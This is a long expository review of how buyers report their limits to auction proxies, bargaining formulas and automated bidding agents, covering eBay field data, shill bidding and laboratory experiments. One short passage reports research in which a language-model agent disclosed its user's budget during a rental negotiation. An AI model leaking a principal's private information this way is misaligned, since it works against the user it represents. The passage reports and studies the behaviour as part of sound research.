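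Users can also gain by understating how much they fear losing the deal. Suppose both agents pass their users' information to a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. With limits of $80 and $40 and no risk aversion, the price is $60. If B states a limit of $60, it drops to $50. Now suppose B can't hide her limit and is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of her gain. The formula then sets the price at $66.67, because someone who fears losing the deal settles for less. She could bring the price back to $60 by claiming no risk aversion. In 1979 the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed that when two people divide a single good in this way, each does best to claim as little risk aversion as the formula permits, whatever the other claims. If both do so, they split the good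 equally.

### Agents that learn

An agent that bids in the same kind of auction thousands of times can learn from the results. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked what users should tell such agents. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over a run of auctions by always entering the single best bid, given its rivals' bids. A regret-minimizing agent brings its average regret per auction toward zero. One common method gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights.

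Suppose two such agents compete in repeated second-price auctions. Their users have reported values of 1 and 0.5, and neither agent may bid more than its user's reported value. The agent with the value of 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The other agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1, and its bids stay scattered across the range. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 under the textbook analysis.

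A user whose true value is 0.4 might face a rival who has reported 0.5. If she reports 0.4, her agent almost always loses. If she reports 1, it wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction. In a one-off auction against someone who had entered 0.5, the same exaggeration would have cost her 0.1. Vickrey's rule makes it safe to give the auctioneer her true value, but giving it to a learning agent is not necessarily best.

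Exaggerating is risky, though. If the user reports a very high value, the price settles near half of her rival's report, so she would pay more than the item is worth to her if the rival reported more than about 0.8. Kolumbus and Nisan find many possible equilibria between the users and no natural way to predict which one they would reach.

First-price auctions have the opposite result. The winning agent pays its own bid, so it learns to shade that bid, as someone bidding by hand has to. It ends up bidding only just above its rival, because if it bids any lower, the rival's agent can profitably outbid it. For a broad class of learning methods, if the pattern of bids settles down, the user with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value, which is the outcome Vickrey's rule was meant to produce. In the long run, a user can't improve on that outcome by misreporting her value to her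 agent.

Truthful reporting isn't always a user's best strategy under the first-price rule. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied first-price auctions for two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. Two users each value a click at 1. In equilibrium, one of them reports as high a value as the system allows and the other reports about 0.54. Together they keep 89 percent of the total value, compared with 69 percent if both report truthfully, and the auctioneer gets the rest. Each would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if they both exaggerate.

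These results describe two users with fixed values who meet repeatedly in the same auction. The second-price problem goes away if the agents begin with a long enough period of random bidding, because they then learn to bid their full values. With many advertisers whose values vary, Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller effect on prices. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the convergence results to agents with other goals and to auctions with reserve prices. None of this gives B a reason to exaggerate when she is buying one grinder.

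The same cause applies outside auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two competing firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Each firm's true cost per unit is 1/2, and if both report it, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8 instead, its agent produces more than it would at the true cost, the other firm's agent cuts back, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. The lie helps because the firm anticipates how the other agent will react, while its own agent only chooses the best response to what the other agent is already doing. When both firms reason this way, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

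### Advertisers and their automated bidders

Online advertisers already delegate on this scale. An advertiser gives an automated bidder a total budget or a target cost per acquisition (the most it will pay per sale, on average) instead of bidding on each ad space itself. Neither number is a reservation value for any particular space. Much of the market has moved from second-price to first-price auctions, according to *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026), so the automated bidder has to estimate what each space is worth and decide how far to shade its bid below that value.

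In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) assume that advertisers want as much value as their constraints allow. They find that reporting those constraints truthfully is not always an advertiser's best strategy in either auction format. In their second-price example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four ad spaces.

| Ad space | Worth to first advertiser | Worth to second advertiser |
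|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |

Each automated bidder bids a fixed fraction of what a space is worth to its advertiser. If both advertisers report their true budgets, the bidders can settle at 70 percent for the first and 91 percent for the second. The first advertiser then wins spaces 1 and 2 for 19.11. If she reports a budget of 10, her bidder can't spend that much. Her bidder ends up bidding full value, and her rival's bids about 22 percent. The rival keeps space 4 for 20, but adding space 3 would cost another 30 and take him just over his budget of 49. By understating her budget, she wins the first three spaces for 10, which is one more space for less money.

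The honest report could have led to the three-space result too. Her lie helps her because it rules out the bad outcome, and how much that should count depends on the definition used. Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction safe for honest advertisers only if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider that too strict. They compare the worst results of honesty and lying for a cautious advertiser, and the best results for an optimistic one. By either standard, an advertiser in a second-price auction never gains by understating its target cost. They didn't prove the same for budgets, which the example is about.

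Alimohammadi and colleagues also find less reason to misreport when competition is intense for every ad space. In first-price auctions, advertisers do best to report honestly if their automated bidders must bid the same fraction of value everywhere, but advertisers might then gain in other ways, such as splitting a campaign into several with different constraints. The platform that runs the auction often supplies the automated bidder too, and Kolumbus and Nisan say one may well wonder whether such a bidder really optimizes for the advertiser.

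### What a loyal agent would have to do

Users can gain by lying to the learning agents, even though these agents are entirely on their side. The agents pursue only the interests their users report, have no stake in the sale and don't pass information to anyone.

The exact condition is about results. Let U(r, r′) be the average gain of a user whose true limit is r and who tells her agent r′, after everyone else has responded to what the agent does. Telling the truth is safe if

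U(r, r) ≥ U(r, r′) for every r′.

In other words, no false number would make the agent serve the buyer better than the true one does. An agent that submits the $90 buyer's number as given fails this test, because she earns $5.28 more by stating $68.33.

For a user to have no reason to understate her limit, the agent has to shade its offers below that limit as well as she could herself. It has to allow for how sellers and rival agents will adapt to its behavior, which regret-minimizing agents don't do. If she would gain from a visible, binding limit below her true one, the agent has to be able to commit to the lower limit even though she has told it the true one. It also has to keep her true limit from the seller, both in this purchase and in later ones. And she has to know that the agent does all this, or she may sensibly give it a lower number.

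Current language models may not meet these conditions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that model negotiators failed to use knowledge of the other side's preferences to get better deals, and that the first concrete figures mentioned strongly influenced the outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents with the theoretical equilibrium of a bargaining game, which is the right kind of test for whether they shade well. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget during a rental negotiation, but it defines loyalty as control over information, and an agent could keep the budget secret and still bargain badly.

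If both sides had agents that met every condition, users could state their true limits and leave the strategy to the software. Some worthwhile deals would still fail, because the agents would shade their offers against each other and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would apply. These agents could even do worse than simpler ones. In the example of the two firms, agents that foresaw each other's reactions might overproduce even if their users reported truthfully, and each firm would again earn 1/50 instead of 1/36.

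## Field data from online auctions: what bidders entered and when

Using an auction site's proxy is simpler than briefing a negotiating agent. Auction sites also publish bid histories, so researchers can check how many people follow eBay's advice to enter their true maximum early, and what doing so costs them.

### When people bid on eBay and Amazon

Roth and Ockenfels downloaded the histories of 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, with 2,279 bidders in all. Half the auctions were on eBay, which had fixed deadlines, and half were on Amazon, which had automatic extensions. On each site, they took 120 auctions of computer equipment and 120 of antiques. They left out auctions with only one bidder and those where the bidding never reached the seller's hidden reserve.

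Amazon's deadline moved whenever someone bid in the last ten minutes, so Roth and Ockenfels timed each bidder's last bid against the deadline in force when it arrived. Suppose one bid came a minute before the scheduled close and another came eight minutes later. The first bid moved the deadline to nine minutes after the scheduled close, so the second counted as arriving two minutes before the deadline.

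| | eBay computers | eBay antiques | Amazon, either category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders whose last bid came in the final five minutes | 9% | 16% | about 1% |
| Auctions with a bid in the final five minutes | 40% | 59% | about 3% |

Of the 240 eBay auctions, 89 had a bid in the last minute and 29 had one in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, only one bid arrived in the last minute.

Late bidding was much more common on eBay than on Amazon, which suggests that bidders were responding to eBay's fixed deadline. People may also bid late because they procrastinate, find the item through a search that lists the soonest-ending auctions first, or want to stay free to bid elsewhere, but these reasons should produce about as much late bidding on both sites. On eBay, bidders also bid later for antiques than for computers, as we would expect if experts were hiding what they knew.

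Experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay and earlier than beginners on Amazon, although the Amazon result was only weakly significant. Roth and Ockenfels measured experience roughly, by each member's feedback number, which grows with completed transactions. People had chosen which site to use, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A preference for eBay among antiques experts, for example, could have widened the difference in timing between the sites, but it's harder to see how it would reverse the effect of experience. A laboratory version, which assigned people to the two ending rules at random, reproduced the difference in timing.

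A sniper may still give the proxy her true limit, but someone who bids several times probably didn't do so at first. In a later analysis of eBay bids, Ockenfels and Roth found that 38 percent of bidders bid at least twice. Of these repeat bidders, 53 percent placed a higher final bid after a maximum already in the system immediately beat their previous one. Another 34 percent placed their final bid after a later rival bid beat their previous one. If the items had purely private values and these bidders had entered their true limits at first, they would have had no reason to return.

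### What late bidders said about their limits

Roth and Ockenfels also wrote to 368 eBay members who had bid in the last minute of an auction, and about 20 percent replied. Of these, 91 percent said they typically planned from early on to bid late, most of them to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About a tenth of the respondents, all experienced antiques bidders, said they bid late to protect information. One wrote that if a known expert bids early, "you have authenticated the item for free."

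Eighty-eight percent of respondents said they had a clear idea early in the auction of what they were willing to pay, though some admitted that other people's bids sometimes influenced them. Fewer than 10 percent seemed unaware of the proxy system, and most of those had a feedback number of zero.

These answers suggest that late bidders typically have a limit in mind and hold it back on purpose. They are weaker evidence about bidders in general. The survey went only to people who had bid late, and people who misunderstand the proxy may be more common among early bidders. Those who replied were also unusually experienced, with an average feedback number of 83, compared with 29 for all the eBay bidders in the auction data. No one compared the limits that respondents said they had with the bids they later made.

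Respondents knew that bidding late was risky. Their median estimates were that 10 percent of their planned late bids reached eBay after the close, and that other events kept them from the computer equally often. eSnipe's failure rate was lower, at 4.5 percent.

### The maximums in eBay's own logs

Published bid histories leave out the winner's maximum. Hu and Bolivar (2008), in *Online Auctions Efficiency*, could see it because they worked at eBay. Their sample was 855,420 auctions, a quarter of all US auctions that ended in the first week of July 2007.

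Sniping was less common in this sample than one might expect from the computer and antiques data. Only 8.4 percent of bids arrived in the last minute, and 0.67 percent came from sniping services. Late bids won about a fifth of the items. Many of these auctions had little competition, with a median of two bids, whereas Roth and Ockenfels included only auctions with at least two bidders.

Late bids won 52 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for bids overall. This doesn't prove that waiting helps. A late bid has to beat a price that is already close to final, so bids that are far too low to win are never recorded. Someone who bids early and raises her bid four times adds at least four losing bids to the average, even if she wins.

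In 81.5 percent of auctions, the winner had authorized more than she paid. Hu and Bolivar expressed this gap as a percentage, using a formula that depends on the number of bids. The result falls between the gap as a share of the winner's maximum and the gap as a share of the price. In the grinder auction, where B entered $80 and paid $66, those shares are 17.5 and 21.2 percent, and the formula gives 19.6 percent. The median result by this formula was 14.9 percent across all auctions, 35.1 percent for items won through sniping services, 1.6 percent for iPhones, and over 50 percent for pre-1940 photographs.

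Hu and Bolivar call this gap consumer surplus, the buyer's gain from the purchase. The gap measures that gain only if the maximum was the buyer's true limit. The iPhone figure is easy to reconcile with true limits, because a bidder who can buy another iPhone at the market price has no reason to bid much more than that, however much she wants one. The large gap for old photographs is harder to interpret. Collectors may have had high limits because there was no substitute. They may also have entered more than their limits, since the winner's maximum has almost no effect on the price unless a rival bids close to it.

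Bidders also often seem to set their maximums without subtracting the full shipping fee, which makes the number they give the proxy too high. In the logs, buyers of 8-gigabyte iPhones tended to pay more in total as the fee rose above about $5. They also paid more in total when shipping was free. Sellers who charge different fees may differ in other ways, so the fees may not explain these differences.

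### Does sniping save money?

In *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, Gray and Reiley (2004) bid on pairs of identical items, such as video games, DVDs and coin sets, with both items in a pair sold by the same seller. They entered the same maximum bid in both auctions, several days before the end of one and ten seconds before the end of the other. They analyzed 59 of their 70 pairs, dropping those where a rival outbid them or eBay removed a listing for suspected piracy.

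The sniped items cost 2.54 percent less on average. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 9.25 percent less to 4.17 percent more, so the true effect could be a worthwhile saving, nothing, or a small loss. Gray and Reiley set their maximums at about the retail or price-guide value so that they would nearly always win. Their experiment therefore measures how sniping affects the price, but it provides little evidence about auctions that an early bidder would lose and a sniper would win.

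Ely and Hossain (2006) also studied those auctions in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*. They assigned themselves a value for each of 20 films on DVD, choosing values at which they expected to win about 90, 60, 40 or 20 percent of the time. They always bid the full value minus shipping, either on the first day or within the last five seconds. They counted their gain as the value minus the total price if they won, and as zero if they lost.

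| | Early bid | Snipe |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 294 | 272 |
| Auctions won | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Average number of rivals who bid | 2.48 | 3.90 |
| Average gain per auction | $1.25 | $1.41 |

After controlling for differences between the auctions, sniping was worth 16 to 18 cents, slightly more than 1 percent of the average value of $14.05. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant only when Ely and Hossain allowed for correlated errors within each of the experiment's two runs, and two groups are very few for such a correction.

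Ely and Hossain explain the small gain as the sum of two opposing effects. An early bid provoked incremental bidders to compete, and the highest rival bid was more than a dollar higher when Ely and Hossain had bid early. But an early bid also seems to have sent some shoppers to other copies of the same film.

Counting rivals isn't enough to show this, because an early bid raises the displayed price, and anyone with a limit below that price never appears in the record, even if nobody is avoiding competition. Ely and Hossain's best evidence that rivals behaved differently is the final price, which was 31 to 40 cents lower in the auctions they sniped. If every rival had eventually bid up to their true limit, the final price wouldn't have depended on when Ely and Hossain bid. As evidence that some shoppers went elsewhere, they point to auctions in which nobody else bid. Their average gain in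 those was $3.63 after an early bid but $2.71 after a snipe, as one would expect if early bids had deterred rivals from bidding on some of the cheaper copies.

Only two of the 272 snipes failed to get through. At that rate, the tacit collusion that Ockenfels and Roth described would gain bidders almost nothing, because it depends on some late bids failing. In the earlier example, where two bidders each valued the item at $100, the collusion would be worth about 72 cents to each of them instead of $15.84.

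A bidder who gave eBay her true maximum for a new DVD on the first day could therefore expect to lose less than 20 cents by doing so. Neither experiment shows what she would lose on a one-of-a-kind item. Her rivals couldn't move on to another copy, so an early bid would still provoke incremental bidders but wouldn't drive others away.

### How sellers find a hidden maximum

A bidder who enters a maximum early also gives a dishonest seller time to look for it. eBay keeps the maximum secret, but the displayed price can reveal it. Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, describe a way to find it, which they call "discover and stop."

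Suppose B has entered $80 for the grinder and is leading at $66. The seller has an accomplice with a separate account. The increment is again $1, so a new bid must be at least $1 above the displayed price.

| Accomplice's bid | Price displayed | What he learns about B's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $67.37 | $68.37 | At least $68.37 |
| $69.37, then $2 more each time up to $77.37 | Up to $78.37 | At least $78.37 |
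| $79.37 | $80.00 | Exactly $80.00 |

After the last bid, the displayed price should have risen to $80.37, but it stopped at $80.00 because eBay never raises it above the leader's maximum. The accomplice now knows that B's maximum is $80, so he stops bidding. B wins and pays $80 instead of $66.

The odd cents matter because most people enter round numbers. If the accomplice had bid $79, the display would have gone to $80 whether B's maximum was $80 or $200. To learn more, he would have had to bid at least $81, and if her maximum was $80, he would have won and the seller would have been left with the grinder. Odd cents can still fail. If B had entered $79, the price would have stood at $78.37 after the bid of $77.37, and the next permitted bid, $79.37, would have beaten her.

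Engelberg and Williams estimate that sellers or their accomplices place 1.39 percent of all eBay bids in this way. In an earlier version of the study, they searched almost 40,000 auctions of event tickets for people who raised their bids within ten minutes and then stopped in second place, less than one increment below the leader's maximum. About 3 percent of bids fit this pattern. An honest incremental bidder can fit it by chance, and they judged about half of these bids to be deliberate. The share of auctions affected could be higher than the share of bids, since each auction attracts several bids. The estimate also leaves out every other method of shilling.

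Engelberg and Williams also tried the shilling method themselves on one of each of 30 pairs of Chicago Cubs tickets. *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tickets that sold averaged $76.65 with shilling and $73.79 without it. Engelberg and Williams's model implies that eBay earns more when sellers shill, even though eBay bans the practice. Traditional auction houses can be more permissive. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) quotes Christie's conditions of sale in New York, which let the auctioneer move the bidding backwards or forwards at will.

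Chen and colleagues looked for shilling of any kind in auctions of used Toyotas on eBay Motors in 2008 and 2009. They scored bidders on suspicious habits, such as bidding almost exclusively in one seller's auctions. They estimated that about 9 percent of bidders were shills and that 22 percent of listings contained shill bids. Shilling raised the sale price by 5.5 percent of the car's Blue Book value (a standard used-car valuation), or $550 for a car valued at $10,000.

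These figures depend heavily on the scoring. eBay showed only the first and last characters of most bidders' names, so Chen and colleagues had to work out which bids came from the same person. When they tested their procedure on bidders with visible names, it identified 81 percent correctly. They had no admitted shills on which to test the second step, identifying shill bidders. An honest customer who keeps losing to other people in a favorite dealer's auctions would look much like a shill.

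Chen and colleagues found that late bidders were less likely than others to be shills. If many buyers sniped to protect themselves from shills, one might have expected the shills to move to the last minute as well.

Sellers might also use a buyer's past bids. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu (2022), in *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions*, tested this in a laboratory, where one seller sold identical items to four buyers in two successive auctions. When the seller could bid in the second, prices rose and buyers earned less. Part of the loss arose because buyers bid more in the first auction than the threat of the seller bidding in the second justified. Showing the seller all the bids from the first auction made little further difference. However, those sellers had only one earlier auction to learn from, and software that collects a buyer's bids over many purchases might make better use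 of them.

### Bids above the fixed price

A proxy can keep a buyer from paying more than the number she entered, but that number may be too high. This is hard to test because researchers don't know what the item is worth to her. Malmendier and Lee (2011), in *The Bidder's Curse*, got around this by studying auctions of items also for sale at a fixed price on the same web page.

If a buyer can get an identical copy at a price F that she would be willing to pay, then v′ in the formula for the reservation value equals v, and

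r = v − (v − F) = F.

Her limit in the auction is F, or v if the item is worth less than F to her. A bid above F is therefore too high whatever v is, so the researcher can identify it as a mistake without knowing v.

Malmendier and Lee applied this to eBay auctions of a board game, Cashflow 101, in 2004. The price went above the simultaneous fixed price in 42 percent of them, and in 48 percent of auctions in a broad sample of other items. Only 17 percent of bidders ever bid above the fixed price, but auctions select the highest bidders. The second-highest bid sets the price, so the price exceeds the fixed price whenever at least two people bid above it. If eight people bid and each has an independent 17 percent chance of doing so, this happens about 41 percent of the time.

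A sensible buyer might occasionally pay more than F. She may not have known the fixed price when she bid, or, after following an auction for days, she may prefer paying a little extra to starting again elsewhere. Malmendier and Lee allow for both, but they argue that such a buyer would have joined the auction only if she expected to pay less than F on average, and the average auction price was above F. They think the most likely explanation is limited attention, with some bidders failing to keep the fixed-price listing in mind. If so, these bidders set their limits wrongly because they left out their best alternative.

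Schneider (2016) challenged this in a published comment. Using Malmendier and Lee's data and new data from eBay, he argued that a key condition for their test may not have held and that the overbidding could be consistent with standard economic behavior. The test requires that bidders can easily find the fixed-price listing and that they regard its item and seller as equally good. If some bidders would have had to search for the listing, or trusted its seller less, they could reasonably have set limits above F. The high prices are not in dispute, but they don't show whether the bidders were careless.

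Careful buyers can also overpay relative to other auctions. Juda and Parkes examined 1,956 eBay auctions of one model of Dell monitor. Some buyers paid more than the closing prices of other auctions available to them. Others never won a monitor, although they had bid more than the closing prices of other auctions. A bidder can't tell in advance which auction will close at a low price, and a separate proxy in each auction can't coordinate her bids. Juda and Parkes proposed a proxy that would acquire options to buy, so it could compare several auctions before committing her to one.

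### Working back from bids to limits

Economists often want to estimate what bidders would have paid, for instance to advise a seller on a reserve price. The simplest method, which treats each bidder's highest bid as her true limit, has several problems.

Incremental bidders may run out of time. If C would have gone to $75 but had entered only $55 when B sniped her at $56, the record shows $55, which is $20 too low. An analyst who assumes only that people don't bid above their limits can conclude that C's limit was at least $55. If C had been watching and had days to respond, her silence would suggest that she wouldn't have paid much more, but her silence after a last-second snipe is no evidence of that.

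The data leave out people who never bid, such as someone with a $60 limit who finds the grinder already at $66, so the recorded bids overstate what shoppers as a whole would pay. The data don't show the winner's maximum either, and the price she paid is only a lower bound on it. Hickman and colleagues showed that estimates of bidders' values also change considerably if the analyst ignores the bid increment and assumes that the winner always pays exactly the second-highest bid.

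eBay can see the winner's maximum, which solves one of these problems. It still has only the number that she typed. B's $80 might be her true limit, or an opening position that she would have raised, or a figure that she put in because she expected to pay much less. Comparing bids with a fixed price reveals some that are too high, but it can't detect a buyer who stated too little, and it needs an identical item on sale nearby.

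Ely and Hossain chose their own values for the items, so they knew exactly what each strategy earned them, but they couldn't see their rivals' values. The 1,791 rivals placed 2,954 bids, and the bid histories don't show which of those bids, if any, were the most the bidder would have paid.

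## Laboratory auctions with assigned values: whether people report a limit they know

An experimenter can know a bidder's limit by setting it herself, a method economists call induced values. She tells a participant that the item is worth, say, $8 to him. If he wins at $6.50, she pays him the $1.50 difference in cash, and if he loses, he gets nothing. The item exists only on the screen, so he has no other use for it, can't buy it elsewhere, and learns nothing about its worth from rival bids. His true limit is therefore $8. If he bids $7 or $9 in a sealed second-price auction, he has misstated it by a dollar.

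The method isolates the simpler task of reporting a limit that people already know, so it can't show how well they work out what real goods are worth to them.

### eBay's and Amazon's rules in the laboratory

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, used assigned values to compare eBay's fixed deadline with Amazon's automatic extension. They divided 180 people into 30 groups of six and formed new pairs within each group for every auction. Values were spread evenly between $6 and $10, the minimum bid was $1 and the increment was 25 cents.

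The timed auctions had two stages. In the early stage, bidding went on until a round passed without a bid, so there was always time to respond. In the late stage, each bidder could make one last bid. A fourth format had no early stage, and each participant submitted one sealed bid. A matching error spoiled some of the last two auctions, so the results cover the first 18.

| Format | What happened to a late bid | Bidders who bid late, first auction | Bidders who bid late, 18th auction | Final bids within 25 cents of value, 18th auction |
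|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic extension | 80% arrived, and an arrival reopened the early stage | about 40% | about 10% | 40% |
| Risky deadline | 80% arrived, then the auction ended | about 40% | about 50% | 73% |
| Safe deadline | All arrived, then the auction ended | about 40% | about 80% | 63% |
| Sealed bid | The only bid, and it always arrived | – | – | 53% |

Ariely and colleagues assigned people to formats at random, so the gap between the automatic-extension format and the two deadline formats must have come from the ending rule alone. The field data couldn't establish this.

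Late bidding was more common with the safe deadline than with the risky one, which helps explain why people snipe. If the tacit collusion described earlier had been the main motive, late bidding should have been more common with the risky deadline, because that collusion works only if some late bids fail. The result is what we would expect if people snipe to keep incremental bidders from responding, since the risk of losing a bid only makes such sniping less profitable. The difference was weakly significant over all 18 auctions and clearly significant from the tenth onward. Under both deadlines, the leading bidder placed late bids almost as often as the trailing one, which suggests that people had planned them.

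Participants also raised their bids in steps, averaging 4.5 bids each in the first auction and 2.5 in the 18th. They knew exactly what the item was worth to them, so neither new information nor second thoughts about their limits can explain the repeated bidding. Ariely and colleagues suggest that some beginners wrongly believe the winner pays her own maximum. In auctions with a fixed deadline, participants who made more early bids tended to earn less.

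### How close the final bids came

In the first seven or so auctions, sealed bids were well below value. Someone with a value of $9 who bids $7 in a timed auction may see that she is losing and raise her bid, but in a sealed auction she finds out only when it is over. With practice, the median final bid reached 100 percent of value in the sealed format and in timed auctions with either deadline. Fewer than 10 percent of final bids in the timed formats exceeded the bidder's value, and fewer than 20 percent in the sealed format.

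Most bidders whose final bids differed from their values under automatic extension probably made no mistake, even though the 40 percent figure looks like the worst result. Suppose a participant with a value of $9 leads with a maximum of $7.50, and her rival has stopped at $7. She has no reason to enter $9, because she will have time to respond if he bids again. This format gave the item to the bidder with the higher value slightly more often than the other formats did. Yet an analyst who read its final bids as true limits would have been off by more than 25 cents for three bidders in five.

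With a fixed deadline, a bidder who stops at $7.50 risks losing to a rival's last-moment bid. Even so, after 17 auctions of practice, more than a quarter of final bids with the risky deadline, and more than a third with the safe one, were still over 25 cents away from the bidder's value.

### Bidding more than the item is worth

Other experiments found the opposite error, with people bidding above their values. In *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) told each bidder her own value but drew the values so that a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. In sealed second-price auctions, prices stayed above the level that truthful bidding would have produced. In ascending auctions, where truthful bidding should lead to the same price, prices settled at that level after a short learning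 period.

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) assigned each bidder a value drawn independently from between $0 and $28.30. In their second-price auctions with five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent were within five cents of it and 6 percent were below. With ten bidders, 58 percent were above. Some earlier experiments had reported that people learned to bid their values, but those experiments hadn't allowed bids above value.

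These participants adjusted their bids in the right direction for each pricing rule. When the winner had to pay their own bid, 92 percent of bids in the five-bidder auctions were below value. Kagel and Levin also invented an auction in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Theory recommends bidding above value in that auction, and 90 percent of bids were above it. Under the second-price rule, participants missed a subtler point, that bidding above value wins additional auctions only when the price is more than the item is worth.

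Experience did little to correct them. Only two of 21 participants ended a session with five or more truthful bids in a row. With five bidders, the winner lost money in about a quarter of auctions, but any one participant lost money in only about 5 percent. Someone who bid too much usually lost the auction or won at a good price, so overbidding looked harmless or even clever.

Stronger feedback may also help explain why Ariely and colleagues saw so little overbidding. If everyone else bid truthfully, someone in their experiment with a value of $8 who bid $9 had a 25 percent chance of meeting a rival in between and overpaying. Under the same assumption, someone in Kagel and Levin's five-bidder auctions with a value of $20 who bid $21 would have overpaid about 5 percent of the time. Later experimenters who varied the losses from overbidding found that bids in second-price auctions responded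 strongly to them. But the two studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the whole explanation.

*Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a re-analysis of Kagel and Levin's data, found that the item went to high-value bidders more reliably as the sessions went on. People overbid just as often, but by more similar amounts. If everyone bids a dollar over their value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but pays a dollar more than if everyone had bid their value. An auction can therefore allocate items well even when its bids are poor measures of people's limits.

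Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, ran sealed second-price auctions over the internet with people who had used eBay heavily. These participants overbid no more than they underbid, so their experience had apparently removed the upward bias, and average revenue was about what truthful bidding would have produced. But they still tended not to bid their values, and the auctions captured a substantially smaller share of the possible gains than earlier laboratory auctions had. When some people bid too high and others too low, the person with the highest value is less likely to win.

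### Rules whose best strategy is easy to see

A bidder's best limit is the value they were assigned in both an ascending auction and a sealed second-price auction, yet people make fewer mistakes in the ascending one. Li (2017) proposed a formal explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Li calls it obviously strategy-proof if people can recognize the dominant strategy without working through each thing their rivals might do.

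Suppose B's plan is S and she considers another plan, S′. Let h be any point at which the two plans first tell her to do different things. S is obviously dominant if, for every S′ and every such h,

best result of S′ from h ≤ worst result of S from h,

where the best and worst are taken over everything the other bidders might do.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides when to quit. B, whose limit is $80, can see what to do at every price without thinking about her rivals. If she quits, she gains nothing. At $60, staying in until $80 can't leave her worse off than quitting, but above $80, staying in can only lose her money.

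In a sealed auction, entering $90 is no better for her than entering $80, because whenever $90 would win at $30, $80 would win at $30 too. But $90 can look better if she compares the worst result of entering $80, which is losing and gaining nothing, with the best result of entering $90, which is winning at perhaps $30 and gaining $50. Avoiding this mistake takes what psychologists and economists call contingent reasoning, which many people find difficult.

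Li proved that when bidders with private values compete for one item, every obviously strategy-proof rule is essentially a version of the ascending clock auction. Rewording the box where bidders enter their maximum therefore cannot make a sealed second-price auction obviously strategy-proof.

### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea on 144 people in groups of four. Half the groups bid in ten sealed second-price auctions and half in ten clock auctions. Each person's value was the sum of a shared amount between $10 and $110, the same for the whole group, and a private amount between $0 and $20. Participants knew only the total. Li measured error as the distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from what it would have been if everyone had bid truthfully.

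| | Sealed | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With truthful bidding, a winner would have gained about $4 on average, so the errors in the standard sealed auctions were larger than the potential profit. The unfamiliar auctions followed the standard ones and tested whether people did better with the clock only because they had seen ascending auctions before. In these, the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a hidden random amount of up to $3 and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Truthful bidding was still best, and the clock still cut the error by more than half.

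Li also tested a task without an auction. Four people were put in a random order of priority, and each received one of four cash prizes. In one version, they took turns choosing from the remaining prizes. In the other, each submitted a ranked list, and the computer followed the same kind of order, giving each person their highest-ranked prize still available. The list works like instructions to a very simple proxy, and ranking a smaller prize above a larger one can never help.

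When 404 people did this once for prizes of up to $15, 40 percent of the games with lists ended differently than they would have with honest lists, compared with 8 percent of the games with turn-taking. A third of the lists were wrong, and the most common mistake was to put the second-largest prize first. Some of these people may have thought the largest prize would be gone before their turn, but listing it first would not have reduced their winnings. Those who submitted wrong lists lost $2.30 on average.

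### Which part of the clock helps

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed auction, the bidder sees the price climb, decides whether to stay in as it climbs, and sees how many rivals remain. Only the second of these differences matters to Li's theory. In 2017, researchers in Berlin repeated his auctions with about 70 people per format and added intermediate formats to separate the effects of the three differences. In two of the added formats, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction in which the computer withdrew each bidder at the price she had entered.

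After the first three rounds, bids were closer to assigned values with the full clock than with plain sealed bidding. The researchers divided that improvement as follows.

| Step from sealed bidding to the full clock | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Watch a clock play out the sealed bids | about 50% |
| Decide live as the clock rises | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Also see how many rivals remain | almost 40% |

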